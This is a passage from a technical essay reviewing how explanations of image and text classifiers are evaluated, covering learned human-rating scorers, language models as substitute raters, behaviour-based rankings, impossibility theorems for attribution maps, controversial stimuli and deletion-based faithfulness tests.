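The scorer also imitates people only moderately well. The table shows Spearman correlations with the most common human rating, using SigLIP as the vision-language model:

| Question | PASTA-score | A single annotator |
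|---|---|---|
| 1. Matches my own explanation | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 2. Can be trusted | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| 3. Easy to understand | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 4. Understandable to many people | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 5. Change after a slight alteration | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| 6. Change after a strong alteration | 0.20 | 0.79 |

The figures in the human column are too high, because each annotator's own rating helps determine the most common one. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, each still agrees with the majority 69% of the time. Leaving out the annotator's own vote would make the comparison fairer and narrow the gap, but the published figures don't show by how much.

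A correlation of 0.50 is too weak to judge a single explanation. It could be good enough to rank methods, because averaging over hundreds of pictures cancels random errors. It won't cancel errors that consistently benefit one method, so the scorer needs testing on methods that were not in its training set. Kazmierczak and colleagues kept the training and test sets separate by picture and by method. But they counted each of the 46 combinations as a separate method, so Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 could be in the training set while Grad-CAM on ViT-B was in the test set.

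Kazmierczak and colleagues provide a better test with two methods that were absent from the training data, RISE and guided backpropagation. They compared the scorer's ranking of these and Grad-CAM with a published ranking based on similarity to simulated human maps. They call the two rankings consistent, but RISE came first in the published ranking and Grad-CAM came first in theirs, by 3.15 to 3.11. Both rankings put guided backpropagation last. (It had come first when Biessmann and Refiano asked people to recognise masked faces, so a method that helps people recognise a picture can still do badly when judged as a heatmap.)

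Adding the predicted label raised the correlation on the first question surprisingly little, from 0.497 to 0.501. The label ought to matter, because a map that marks a dog should get a low rating if the prediction was "cat". Perhaps the label can usually be inferred from the picture, or perhaps the scorer relied mostly on how the heatmap looks.

Kazmierczak and colleagues then used the scorer to compare four sizes of CLIP. Predicted ratings fell as the network grew for methods based on activations, such as Grad-CAM, but not for LIME and SHAP. The team suspects that larger transformers store information in a few background patches with unusually strong activations, which show up in the maps. If so, preferences measured on ResNet-50 poorly predict preferences for much larger networks.

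### Choosing explanations for approval and optimising them for it

An automatic score makes it easy to pick the explanation that people will probably like best. For each picture, Kazmierczak and colleagues computed maps with 13 methods, all for the same ResNet-50, and kept the one with the highest predicted rating on the first question. They chose FullGrad's map almost half the time. The chosen maps had an average faithfulness of 0.0627 on a test that alters the input and records changes in the output, compared with 0.0579 for all the maps. The team concludes that selecting maps by predicted rating doesn't compromise faithfulness.

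They also went further and built the score into an explanation method. RISE normally weights each random mask by its class score. The modified version uses

weight = λ × predicted human rating + (1 − λ) × class score

With λ = 0, this is ordinary RISE. With λ = 1, the class score disappears, and the explained model can influence the map only through the label it predicted. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that this setting neglects the model's true behaviour. They show the results for two pictures:

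| λ | Indoor scene: rating | Indoor scene: faithfulness | Building: rating | Building: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.13 | 0.098 | 2.82 | 0.069 |
| 0.7 | 4.19 | 0.087 | 2.96 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 4.32 | 0.033 | 3.15 | 0.067 |

For the indoor scene, raising the predicted rating by 0.19 points reduced the measured faithfulness by two thirds. The team observed that the fully optimised map marked some regions without any basis and left out others. For the building, faithfulness barely changed. These two pictures show that the problem can occur, but they are too few to estimate how often it does.

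It is also unclear whether people would have liked the optimised maps better. Kazmierczak and colleagues report no human ratings of these maps, and the scorer's typical error on the first question is about one point, several times the gains in the table. Optimisation tends to find inputs whose predicted scores are too high, so the true gain could easily be smaller than predicted, or zero.

Selection is safer because every candidate is produced by examining the model, so the result can't be less faithful than the worst candidate. But this gives little protection when the model has a fault, because if any method produced a map that hid the fault, the scorer would probably pick it. Explanations matter most in such cases, and an average over ordinary pictures and a competent network is little evidence about them.

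### Language models as substitute raters

PASTA's scorer needed hundreds of thousands of human ratings before it could rate explanations. A general-purpose language model can rate an explanation without first collecting such ratings, given the questions, and can also write a justification.

In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 38 people with GPT-4o and a small Mistral model, running each model 38 times to match the number of people. The judges had to tell two species of iris apart using four measurements of the flower. Each judge worked with a LIME explanation, examples of similar flowers, or no explanation, then guessed the species and rated five statements.

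GPT-4o's ratings of LIME did not differ significantly from people's on any statement, but its ratings of the similar flowers differed on four of the five. The reverse was true for Mistral. The statement about understanding was the only one on which neither model's ratings differed significantly from people's for either kind of explanation. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models are not yet ready to replace human judges.

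People's ratings showed no significant difference between LIME and the similar flowers on any of the five statements, but GPT-4o's ratings differed significantly on all five and Mistral's on four. A researcher who ranked the two methods with either model as the judge would have reported differences that the human ratings didn't show. One reason is that 38 runs of the same model are much more alike than 38 people, so even tiny differences become statistically significant.

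GPT-4o was also equally accurate at guessing the species with and without an explanation, whereas people's accuracy depended on having one. It probably didn't need the explanation, because the prompt included the flower's measurements and the averages for both species. Its accuracy therefore can't show whether an explanation is useful to people.

A newer and much larger study reports stronger agreement. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of models for tabular data on eight questions about qualities such as clarity, actionability and faithfulness. They collected about 138,000 ratings. To validate them, they recruited 48 people online and found a Spearman correlation of 0.69 between the average human ratings and GPT-5.4's.

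That figure comes from 32 pairs of averages, for four explanations and eight questions. Pooling the questions can produce a high correlation even if the judges disagree about which explanation is better:

| Explanation and question | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| A, clarity | 6 | 5 |
| B, clarity | 5 | 6 |
| A, actionability | 3 | 2 |
| B, actionability | 2 | 3 |

In this invented example, people rate A higher than B on both questions, while the language model rates B higher on both. The pooled correlation is still 0.6, because people and the model both give higher marks for clarity than for actionability.

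The correlations for single questions avoid this problem. In *XAI-Arena* they ranged from 1.0 for simplicity and transparency to −0.89 for actionability, where GPT-5.4 ranked the explanations in almost the opposite order to people. None of these numbers is reliable, because there were only four explanations, and two random orders of four items have a 1 in 24 chance of being identical. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call the single-question results exploratory and say that their system should complement human evaluation, not replace it.

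The faithfulness ratings have a different weakness, which is that they may partly reflect SHAP's reputation in GPT-5.4's training data. GPT-5.4's prompt named the explanation method and the type of model. The method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the ratings, and SHAP was rated highest. Swapping the method names would be an easy way to check whether the ratings follow the names or the explanations. For SHAP and LIME, the ratings also had almost no correlation (−0.13) with a test that removes the most important features and measures how much the output changes.

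Newer language models may well imitate human raters more closely. That would make ratings cheaper, but a language model given only the explanation has no more evidence about the explained model than a human rater does.

### Who the raters are

PASTA's 24 annotators were aged 19 to 37, and all lived in India. They were trained in deep learning and explanation methods and could discuss anything confusing at weekly meetings. This probably made their answers more consistent, but it also makes the annotators less typical of the people who will see explanations in ordinary products. Kazmierczak and colleagues found fairly similar agreement across age groups and between men and women, but acknowledge that a shared cultural background could bias the ratings.

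Fifteen of the annotators also described what made a picture belong to its class and drew boxes around the relevant parts. They gave slightly higher ratings to concept-based explanations that resembled their own descriptions. Their ratings of maps were correlated with the amount of attribution outside their boxes, but not with the amount inside. So a high rating does not necessarily mean that a map highlights the region the annotator considers important.

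Some of the pictures required knowledge that the annotators may not have had. In one collection, the networks classify buildings as Baroque, Gothic, Renaissance or Hispanic-Muslim, and the listed concepts include ogee arches and solomonic columns. Someone who can't recognise a Renaissance façade can judge whether a heatmap looks tidy, but hardly whether it marks the right evidence. An architectural historian might well rate the same maps differently.

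Other studies recruit different kinds of people. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) used 200 participants from 21 countries, with no eligibility requirements. They saw heatmaps without the corresponding text prompts and learned the correct target only after answering. This tests whether people can identify a map's subject from the map itself, which approval ratings alone don't measure. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated whether a map gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether they trusted the classification.

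Technical training should help people notice a strange map, as it did when students saw the snow explanations for the wolf classifier, but it doesn't let them tell whether a sensible-looking map is true. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, warn that people in user studies tend to overestimate how well they understand a model, which distorts the results. They also note that a test can be reliable without being valid. High agreement among PASTA's annotators makes their ratings repeatable, but they could all approve of the same false map.

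Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues tried to cover different audiences by telling GPT-5.4 to answer as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. The simulated end user generally gave the lowest ratings, especially for simplicity and clarity. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't compare the simulated ratings with those of real people in the four roles. A direct test would be to give the same explanations to lay people and specialists and compare their rankings. PASTA's annotators and the computer vision students rated different maps, so their answers can't be compared this way.

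Even a specialist's approval does not show that an explanation improves the specialist's work. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with attribution maps, describes a study in which the maps alone did not make diagnoses more accurate, but accuracy improved when they were shown with the AI's predictions and confidence scores. A hospital choosing an explanation method would therefore learn more from measuring how accurately its doctors diagnose with each method than from asking them which heatmap they prefer.

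## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about reasons

People's approval of a heatmap is no evidence about the model behind it. The model's behaviour is evidence, and Muzellec and colleagues use it to rank explanation methods for systems they cannot open. But they observe which images a system recognises and draw a conclusion about which pixels it relies on. That step requires five assumptions:

| Assumption | What researchers have checked |
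|---|---|
| A network that succeeds and fails on the same ordinary photographs as the target relies on the same evidence | Untested in MAPS, which uses it to choose the reference model |
| The explanation method is faithful to the reference model | Tests with random weights count against some methods but can't confirm the others |
| A mask removes information without adding misleading cues | Changing the background left the general pattern intact for one pair of networks |
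| A calibration on pairs of networks carries over to people or closed models | People tested two of the twelve methods, and the order was as predicted |
| The behavioural data are reliable | Every human data set in MAPS had a reliability above 0.8 |

The last assumption has the best support, although even reliable data may not be enough to choose between networks. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) examines a popular measure of whether two systems make mistakes on the same images. The measure's confidence intervals suggest that the gap between people and networks is probably real, but they are too wide to show which of two networks is closer to people. MAPS uses a correlation instead, and its comparison with people covers 1,280 photographs, so the standard error is about 0.02. Two networks whose correlations with people differ by only 0.01 are therefore effectively tied.

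### Two features and four rules

A small example shows why the other assumptions matter. Suppose a classifier decides whether a photograph shows a dog, and only two features can affect its answer: the animal and the lawn behind it. In all the ordinary photographs, the two occur together. Every dog is on a lawn, and every photograph without a dog also lacks a lawn. The table shows four rules the classifier could follow, with 1 for "dog" and 0 for "no dog":

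| What is visible | Needs the dog | Needs the lawn | Needs both | Accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and lawn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lawn only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of the dog** | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **Shapley value of the lawn** | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which is the average change in the output when a feature appears, taken over every order in which the features could appear. Under the rule that needs both features, the dog changes the output by 0 if it appears before the lawn and by 1 if it appears after, so its value is ½. Under the rule that accepts either feature, the dog changes the output by 1 if it appears before the lawn and by 0 if it appears after, so its value is again ½.

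All four rules give the same answers on ordinary photographs, so we can't distinguish them by testing more such photographs. Yet the rule that needs the dog and the rule that needs the lawn have opposite maps, so behaviour on ordinary inputs doesn't determine the map. The rule that needs both and the rule that accepts either have identical maps but give different answers when one feature is missing, so knowing the map isn't enough to predict behaviour on altered inputs.

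Changing the explanation method does not solve the problem. Integrated gradients also gives ½ to each feature under both of the last two rules, when they are written as the smooth functions xy and x + y − xy and the baseline is zero. Occlusion does distinguish them, because hiding either feature lowers the output by 1 under the rule that needs both and leaves it unchanged under the rule that accepts either. But occlusion would also return a map of zeros for a broken classifier that answers "dog" to every input.

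Two more images would show which rule the model follows, one with only the dog and one with only the lawn. Both are necessary, because the dog-only image can't distinguish the rule that needs the dog from the rule that accepts either. With 20 features there are about a million combinations, so experimenters have to choose which ones to show.

MAPS chooses the combinations that keep the reference model's highest-ranked pixels, which catches some mismatches. If the reference needs the dog and the target needs the lawn, the EMI shows the dog and only the reference recognises it. But if the target accepts either feature, both systems answer "dog" and the difference goes unnoticed, because no EMI shows the lawn alone. The reverse masks that the team dropped would reveal it, which is a good reason to bring them back, especially for human viewers, who can often recognise a photograph from several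 different sets of pixels.

The mask can also mislead. Cutting the dog out of the photograph leaves a dog-shaped grey hole in the lawn. A classifier that relies on the dog might detect this silhouette and still output "dog", making it seem that either the dog or the lawn is enough. An experimenter can avoid the hole by replacing features instead of deleting them, for example by putting the dog on a beach and a cat on the lawn. The edges of a pasted animal could still provide a cue, but they would be present in both pictures.

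Real photographs contain pairings less obvious than dogs and lawns. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, point out that owners tend to photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could separate pets from wild animals by camera traces that people can't see. It would match people's answers very well, and a network that relied on the animals' appearance instead might match them less well.

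### What a map can prove about a model

Even if the reference model has the right strategy, its map may be a poor guide to how it would respond to a changed input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for explanation methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

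The theorem also requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about. For example, a black image lies outside the range of small changes to most photographs. In addition, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models, which do not meet it.

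Under these conditions, any attribution value is compatible with any behaviour near the input. The simplest case is a model whose only input is the brightness of one pixel. The pixel's current brightness is 0.6 and the baseline is 0, so completeness forces its attribution to equal f(0.6) − f(0):

| | f(0) | f(0.5) | f(0.6) | f(0.7) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
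| Model B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Making the pixel slightly brighter raises model A's output and lowers model B's, yet the attribution is 0.5 for both. Someone who reads a positive attribution as "more of this feature would raise the score" would be wrong about model B.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the model behaves in a certain way. The user's sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when it is absent. For complete and linear methods, the guaranteed values satisfy

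sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss scores exactly 1, with ½ for each. But the guarantee has to cover every model in the set, including ones that training might never produce, so the theorem doesn't show that maps of ordinary trained networks are this bad.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, ten for each of eight data sets. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the numerical tables, but all five methods were close to guessing on the three image data sets.

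That is a bad result for anyone who wants to interpret single pixels, and it applies to SmoothGrad, the method MAPS ranks highest. It is less damaging to EMIs because the image experiments changed only one pixel at a time, which usually has very little effect on how a network classifies a photograph. An EMI shows or hides hundreds or thousands of pixels at once, and a map could rank large regions well while being useless for single pixels.

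The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients if the user asks only about sufficiently small changes, but newer proofs in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* do cover them. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might respond to other inputs that the prediction hadn't already ruled out. If all we know is that the model is a differentiable function, its gradient at one point is not informative. If the model can be any decision tree, SHAP isn't informative either. The results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

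Explanations become informative once the model is known to be simple. Suppose the output is 0.5 and its slope with respect to some feature is 2. If the slope changes by at most 4 per unit of the feature, increasing the feature by 0.1 must give an output between 0.68 and 0.72. Without a limit on how fast the slope can change, the output could be almost anything. SHAP similarly becomes informative for decision trees of limited depth. Günther and colleagues' proofs cover tabular data and leave images to future work, but the need to know that a model is simple is a general problem for closed models. Researchers can study the smoothness of an open reference model, or train it to be smooth, but they rarely have any such guarantee for a closed target.

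Querying the model repeatedly is a more reliable way to find out how it responds. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model whose output can't change faster than its input. Their test for whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by 1% has a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6ⁿ after n random queries, so five queries are enough to exceed 90%. The test never gives a false positive. Testing ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, takes roughly 20,000 queries. This is many queries, but they let users answer their question directly, without a map.

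### Does the best-fitting network share the target's strategy?

MAPS chooses the network whose behaviour best matches the target's as its reference. Avitan and Golan (2025) asked in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* how often a best fit of this general kind identifies the right network. They used about 4.5 million judgments in which people picked the odd one out of three photographs.

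A network can do this task by converting each photograph into a list of numbers and picking the photograph that doesn't belong to the most similar pair. Researchers often improve the match with people by fitting a linear transformation, which reweights and mixes the numbers to suit the human answers. Avitan and Golan did this for 20 vision networks and then ran a simulation:

1. Adjust the randomness of each fitted network so that its answers vary as much as people's do.
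2. Pick one network and let it answer the trials in place of the human participants.
3. Fit all 20 networks to these answers from scratch, and see which of them best predicts answers to new trials.
4. Repeat with every network as the source of the answers.

The best fit is not a safe guide to which network produced the answers. With a few thousand trials, the network that produced them fit best less than 20% of the time (guessing would be right 5% of the time). With 100,000 trials, which Avitan and Golan consider typical of small-scale experiments, it fit best less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it did so less than 80% of the time. When they added ten more networks, the figure for the largest data set fell to about 70%.

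The mistakes were systematic. One version of CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, often predicted other networks' answers better than those networks did. Giving every network the same number of adjustable parameters didn't fix this. Less flexible fitting made it easier to identify the right network, but it also made the networks worse at predicting people. A researcher who chooses the analysis that best predicts people therefore tends to choose one that is bad at identifying the right network.

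These percentages don't transfer directly to MAPS. MAPS compares a network's accuracies with the target's without fitting the network to the target's answers. This is much more rigid, so it should be better at telling networks apart.

In another respect, the problem is harder in MAPS than in the simulation. As Avitan and Golan point out, the simulation always included the correct network among the candidates, whereas none of the 11 networks in MAPS is a human visual system. ConvNeXt was the closest to people, with a correlation of 0.53 across the 1,280 photographs, at most 60% of the noise ceiling. ResNet-50 and VGG19, the worked example in the calibration, correlated at 0.74. So the team calibrated its method on at least one pair of systems that were considerably more alike than ConvNeXt and people, and that had learned from the same photographs as each other.

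Muzellec and colleagues could use the existing data to test how much this matters. For each of the 11 networks, they could check whether the reference chosen by behaviour also has maps closer to that network's than the ten candidates do on average. They compare explanation methods within each chosen pair but don't report this comparison between candidates. They could also repeat the calibration with deliberately poor references. If the behavioural ranking stopped tracking map similarity once two networks correlated at only 0.5, the ranking would be hard to trust when applied to people.

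Older evidence also suggests that networks can behave more like people while using less human strategies. Across the 11 networks in MAPS, more accurate networks matched people's image-by-image accuracies much better, with a correlation of 0.90. But *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) compares 84 networks with human data on which parts of a picture matter and how people use them, and reports that more accurate networks used less human strategies. If both patterns hold for the same networks, choosing a reference by its behaviour could favour networks with less human strategies. The two studies used different images and networks, though, and a measured strategy depends partly on how it is measured.

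Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, treat predicting behaviour and explaining it as separate aims. They regard image-by-image agreement as a much stricter test than average accuracy, which supports MAPS's choice of measure. But they count this agreement as a test of prediction, and judge that heatmaps do not yet sufficiently explain what networks have learned.

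### Six networks that predict the same ratings

*Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against inferring reasons from behaviour. The researchers asked whether networks that predict the same human judgments also give the same explanations. The judgments were 25 people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated pictures looked. The researchers excluded art, illustrations and other images that weren't meant to look real, which left 1,367 pictures.

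They took six network designs with existing weights and froze everything except a small added part, which learned to predict the average rating. They trained ten copies of each design with different random starting points and different divisions of the pictures. The best designs reached a correlation of about 0.63 with people's ratings, almost 80% of the noise ceiling of 0.82.

Their maps disagreed far more between designs than within them:

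| Method | Between copies of one design | Between designs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.78 to 0.99 | Low to moderate |
| LIME | 0.76 to 0.88 | Mostly low |
| Pixel masking | Not measured | Near zero, except 0.35 between the two VGG networks |

Pixel masking is a form of occlusion that covers squares of three sizes around every pixel and averages the changes in the output. Checking its consistency between copies of the same network would have taken hours per picture, so Re Depaolini and Hasson did not measure it. Without that figure, the near-zero agreement between network designs is hard to interpret. The designs may rely on different parts of the pictures, or the method may be so noisy that even two copies would disagree.

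The Grad-CAM result is more convincing, because the maps were stable within each design. Some of this stability comes from the setup, since all ten copies of a design shared the same frozen features and differed only in how they combined them. Still, random variation in training the added part can't explain most of the disagreement between designs. Either the networks use different evidence or Grad-CAM represents them differently, for example because their last layers have grids of different sizes. Re Depaolini and Hasson didn't run sanity checks on the methods for these networks, so they can't fully separate these two explanations.

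For the two VGG networks, they have evidence that doesn't depend on maps. People's ratings of authenticity correlated at 0.84 with their ratings of picture quality, so a network could predict one quite well by tracking the other. To check this, Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part of both the authenticity ratings and the networks' predictions that quality could account for, and correlated what was left:

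| Network | Correlation with authenticity | Correlation after removing quality |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 |

The VGG networks predicted authenticity slightly better than EfficientNetB3, but they relied almost entirely on quality to do so. This is a real-data case of the dog and the lawn, in which two cues usually occur together and networks that rely on different ones score about equally well. Someone choosing a reference by its correlation with people's judgements would have preferred VGG19 to EfficientNetB3, and VGG19's maps would mostly have shown what makes a picture look well made.

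The weaker correlations after removing quality also mean that even the better networks captured only a little of what is specific to authenticity. Re Depaolini and Hasson reasonably conclude that explanations from models that successfully predict behaviour are, for now, weak evidence about how people make these judgments. One of the designs may still be right, but the correlations with people don't show which.

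### Where this conflicts with MAPS

At first, the two studies seem to contradict each other. Muzellec and colleagues found that behaviour tracks the similarity of maps, while Re Depaolini and Hasson found weakly related maps in networks that predict people about equally well. But they measured different things:

| | MAPS calibration | Authenticity study |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recognising one of ten objects | Predicting how authentic a picture looks |
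| Behaviour compared | Two networks with each other, on masked images | Each network with people, on intact pictures |
| Explanation methods | Twelve, including SmoothGrad and occlusion | Grad-CAM, LIME and pixel masking |
| Question about maps | Which methods make the maps of two networks most similar? | How similar are the maps? |

The last row removes much of the contradiction. A ranking only compares methods with each other, so behaviour could recover it perfectly even if every method gave the two networks quite different maps. If the two networks' maps correlated at 0.20 under one method, 0.10 under another and 0.05 under a third, the order would be clear, but none of the reference model's maps would be a good substitute for the target's.

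The networks in the authenticity study may also have behaved less alike than their scores suggest. Two sets of predictions that each correlate at 0.63 with people's ratings can have any correlation with each other from −0.21 to 1. Muzellec and colleagues matched their networks directly, whereas Re Depaolini and Hasson report how closely each design's predictions matched people's ratings but not how closely the designs' predictions matched one another. They got their best results by averaging the predictions of all 60 trained copies, which raised the correlation with people's ratings to 0.73. Averaging cancels random errors, but part of the gain may have come from combining designs that had picked up different information.

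Objects are also easier to locate in a picture than evidence that the picture is fake. An elephant occupies a definite part of a photograph, and most networks that recognise elephants probably use some of that part. A picture can look fake because of its lighting, its texture or one badly drawn hand, so networks can correctly identify a fake from different evidence. Maps of object recognition therefore may not disagree as much as these did.

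The studies conflict over what a researcher can conclude from a network's good match with people. Muzellec and colleagues chose ConvNeXt because it matched people on intact photographs, and they treat its best maps as a guide to human strategies. The authenticity study shows that a network chosen for its match with people may rely on a correlated cue. The human experiment with EMIs offers some protection against this, since people recognised objects from the pixels ConvNeXt's maps marked, but it tests only whether those pixels are enough for people to recognise the objects.

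Researchers could settle most of this with a joint experiment. They could match the authenticity networks directly with each other, show them EMIs and reverse masks, and check whether pairs that still behave alike have more similar maps. If so, masked behaviour provides the information missing from a match on ordinary pictures. Otherwise, the MAPS result may be specific to recognising objects.

### Images on which the models disagree

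When two models behave alike on ordinary images, an experimenter can look for images on which they differ. Golan and colleagues call these controversial stimuli. People can't agree with both models about such an image, so their responses must count against at least one of them.

Take two networks that recognise handwritten digits. To find an image that network A sees as a 7 and network B sees as a 3, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score

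min{ A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7) }

where A(7) is network A's probability that the image contains a 7, and so on. Taking the minimum means that all four conditions have to hold. If A gives 0.90 to 7 and 0.10 to 3, while B gives 0.80 to 3 and 0.15 to 7, the score is 0.80. If B agrees with A that the digit is a 7 and gives 3 only 0.10, the score falls to 0.10. Golan and colleagues accepted images that scored at least 0.75.

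They compared nine digit networks in this way. Thirty people saw 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each digit was to be present. The network that best predicted their ratings overall had learned what each digit looks like and could generate new examples. Most of the others had only learned to tell digits apart, but they predicted the ratings better on the ordinary digits alone. An experimenter who used only ordinary images would therefore have chosen a different kind of model.

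A second experiment, with 60 people and seven networks that classify small photographs, gave a similar result. A hybrid network trained both to classify pictures and to model what they look like did best overall, but VGG-16, a conventional network, did best on the ordinary photographs. In both experiments, every network fell short of the noise ceiling. Many images designed to make two conventional networks disagree looked like meaningless patterns to people, yet both networks assigned them to classes with high confidence, which is evidence against both networks.

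This approach could improve the choice of a reference model. The program adjusts images using the candidate networks, which are open, and needs only answers from the target. If ConvNeXt and another network match people about equally well on ordinary photographs, a few hundred images on which they disagree would be better evidence of which is closer to people than thousands more photographs on which they agree. Golan and colleagues warn that the number of images needed grows quickly with the number of models and categories. Covering every pair of digits took 90 images for each pair of digit networks.

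Controversial images also share a weakness with masks. An image that started as noise may be so unlike a photograph that the answers reveal more about how a system handles strange pictures than about how it normally recognises a dog. Golan and colleagues suggest also searching large collections for natural images on which the models disagree. Comparing answers can rule out a network whose strategy differs from the target's, but it can't show which pixels the target used. To find that out, the experimenter still has to change parts of the picture and see whether the answer changes.

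## Whether explanations people agree with are true to the model

Researchers usually test whether an attribution map is faithful by changing parts of the input and watching how the output changes. If the map is right about what drove the output, hiding its highest-ranked pixels should change the output more than hiding other pixels. These tests only require queries, so they work on any closed model that returns scores. Researchers can then compare the results with how much people agree with the same map.

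### Hiding what the map marks

The deletion test greys out an image step by step, starting with the pixels the map ranks highest, and records the model's score at each step. A good map makes the score fall early, so a smaller area under the score curve is better. In the earlier photograph of a dog and a ball, the score for "dog" was 0.90, and it fell to 0.30 without the head and to 0.70 without the body. The table continues this example with invented scores for two maps. One map ranks the head first and the body second, and the other reverses them. Both rank the wall third and the ball last.

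| Patches hidden | Head first | Body first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Area under the curve** | 0.22 | 0.32 |

Each step hides a quarter of the image, so the area for the head-first map is 0.25 × (0.90/2 + 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.10/2) = 0.22, and that map does better. (The score rises to 0.10 at the end because a classifier with ten categories has nothing left to go on.)

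The insertion test starts with a grey image and uncovers the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. If "dog" scores 0.74 with only the head visible, 0.93 with the head and body, and 0.95 with the wall as well, the head-first map has an insertion area of 0.78.

For text, explanations often take the form of a rationale, a set of words or passages offered as the reason for the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, test rationales with two differences:

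comprehensiveness = score for the full input − score without the rationale

sufficiency = score for the full input − score for the rationale alone

If the dog's head were a rationale, its comprehensiveness would be 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and its sufficiency 0.90 − 0.74 = 0.16. A good rationale has a high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, a sufficiency close to zero, because the model should be about as confident with the rationale alone as with everything. (A chatbot's written reasons may contain words that never appeared in the input, which leaves nothing to delete.)

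### Separate scores for agreement and faithfulness

ERASER is a benchmark of seven text collections, including film reviews, reports of medical trials and factual claims, in which people have marked the passages that support the correct answer. DeYoung and colleagues measure human agreement by comparing a model's rationale with these passages. A passage in the rationale counts as a match if its intersection over union with a marked passage is above 0.5. They also score the overlap word by word and, for methods that give every word a graded score, check whether the marked words rank highest.

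The benchmark reports these scores separately from comprehensiveness and sufficiency and gives none of them priority. The two kinds of score can diverge on film reviews. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, cite evidence that classifiers built on the language model BERT largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A rationale that quoted the reviewer's complaints about the plot would match what people marked, but deleting those complaints would hardly change the classifier's output.

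A low agreement score can be misleading too. Annotators usually mark enough text to justify the answer, but not always all the text that would. If two sentences each settle the question and the annotators marked only one, a rationale that correctly identifies the other as the one the model used gets no credit. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive markings for some of the test texts. Annotators also disagree with each other. On the six collections with reported agreement figures, their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.62 to 0.85.

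### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to all these tests is that the altered inputs are unlike the training data. When a photograph has grey holes or a review is missing words, the score may fall because the input is unusual, whether or not the alteration removed evidence the model was using.

The choice of filling can also favour particular methods. Colin, Fel and colleagues point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a test that replaces pixels with a baseline gives better scores to methods that use the same baseline internally, so greying out pixels favours occlusion with a grey square. Rawal and colleagues show a more extreme case, in which a metric adds random Gaussian noise to the input and measures the squared error of a linear formula's predictions. The explanation LIME would produce with that noise then gets the best possible score by definition,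 whatever the model.

Filling the gap more realistically creates a different problem. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between filling a gap with values from a reference distribution and filling it with values that are likely given what remains visible. The two are equivalent only if the features are independent. The earlier classifier relies entirely on the lawn. If every dog is on a lawn, a program that hides the lawn and fills the gap with whatever usually surrounds a dog will put the lawn back. The output stays the same, so the only feature the model uses appears to have no effect.

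The ROAR test removes the highest-ranked pixels from the images and retrains the network, so that masked images are no longer unfamiliar to it. But this produces a new network, which may learn to use evidence the original ignored, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial model.

### What people learn about a model from its maps

Colin and colleagues tested explanations without altering images. In each of three rounds of their 2022 study, participants looked at five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. One group saw only the images and answers, six groups also saw maps from one explanation method each, and a control group saw maps of visually striking regions, computed without the model.

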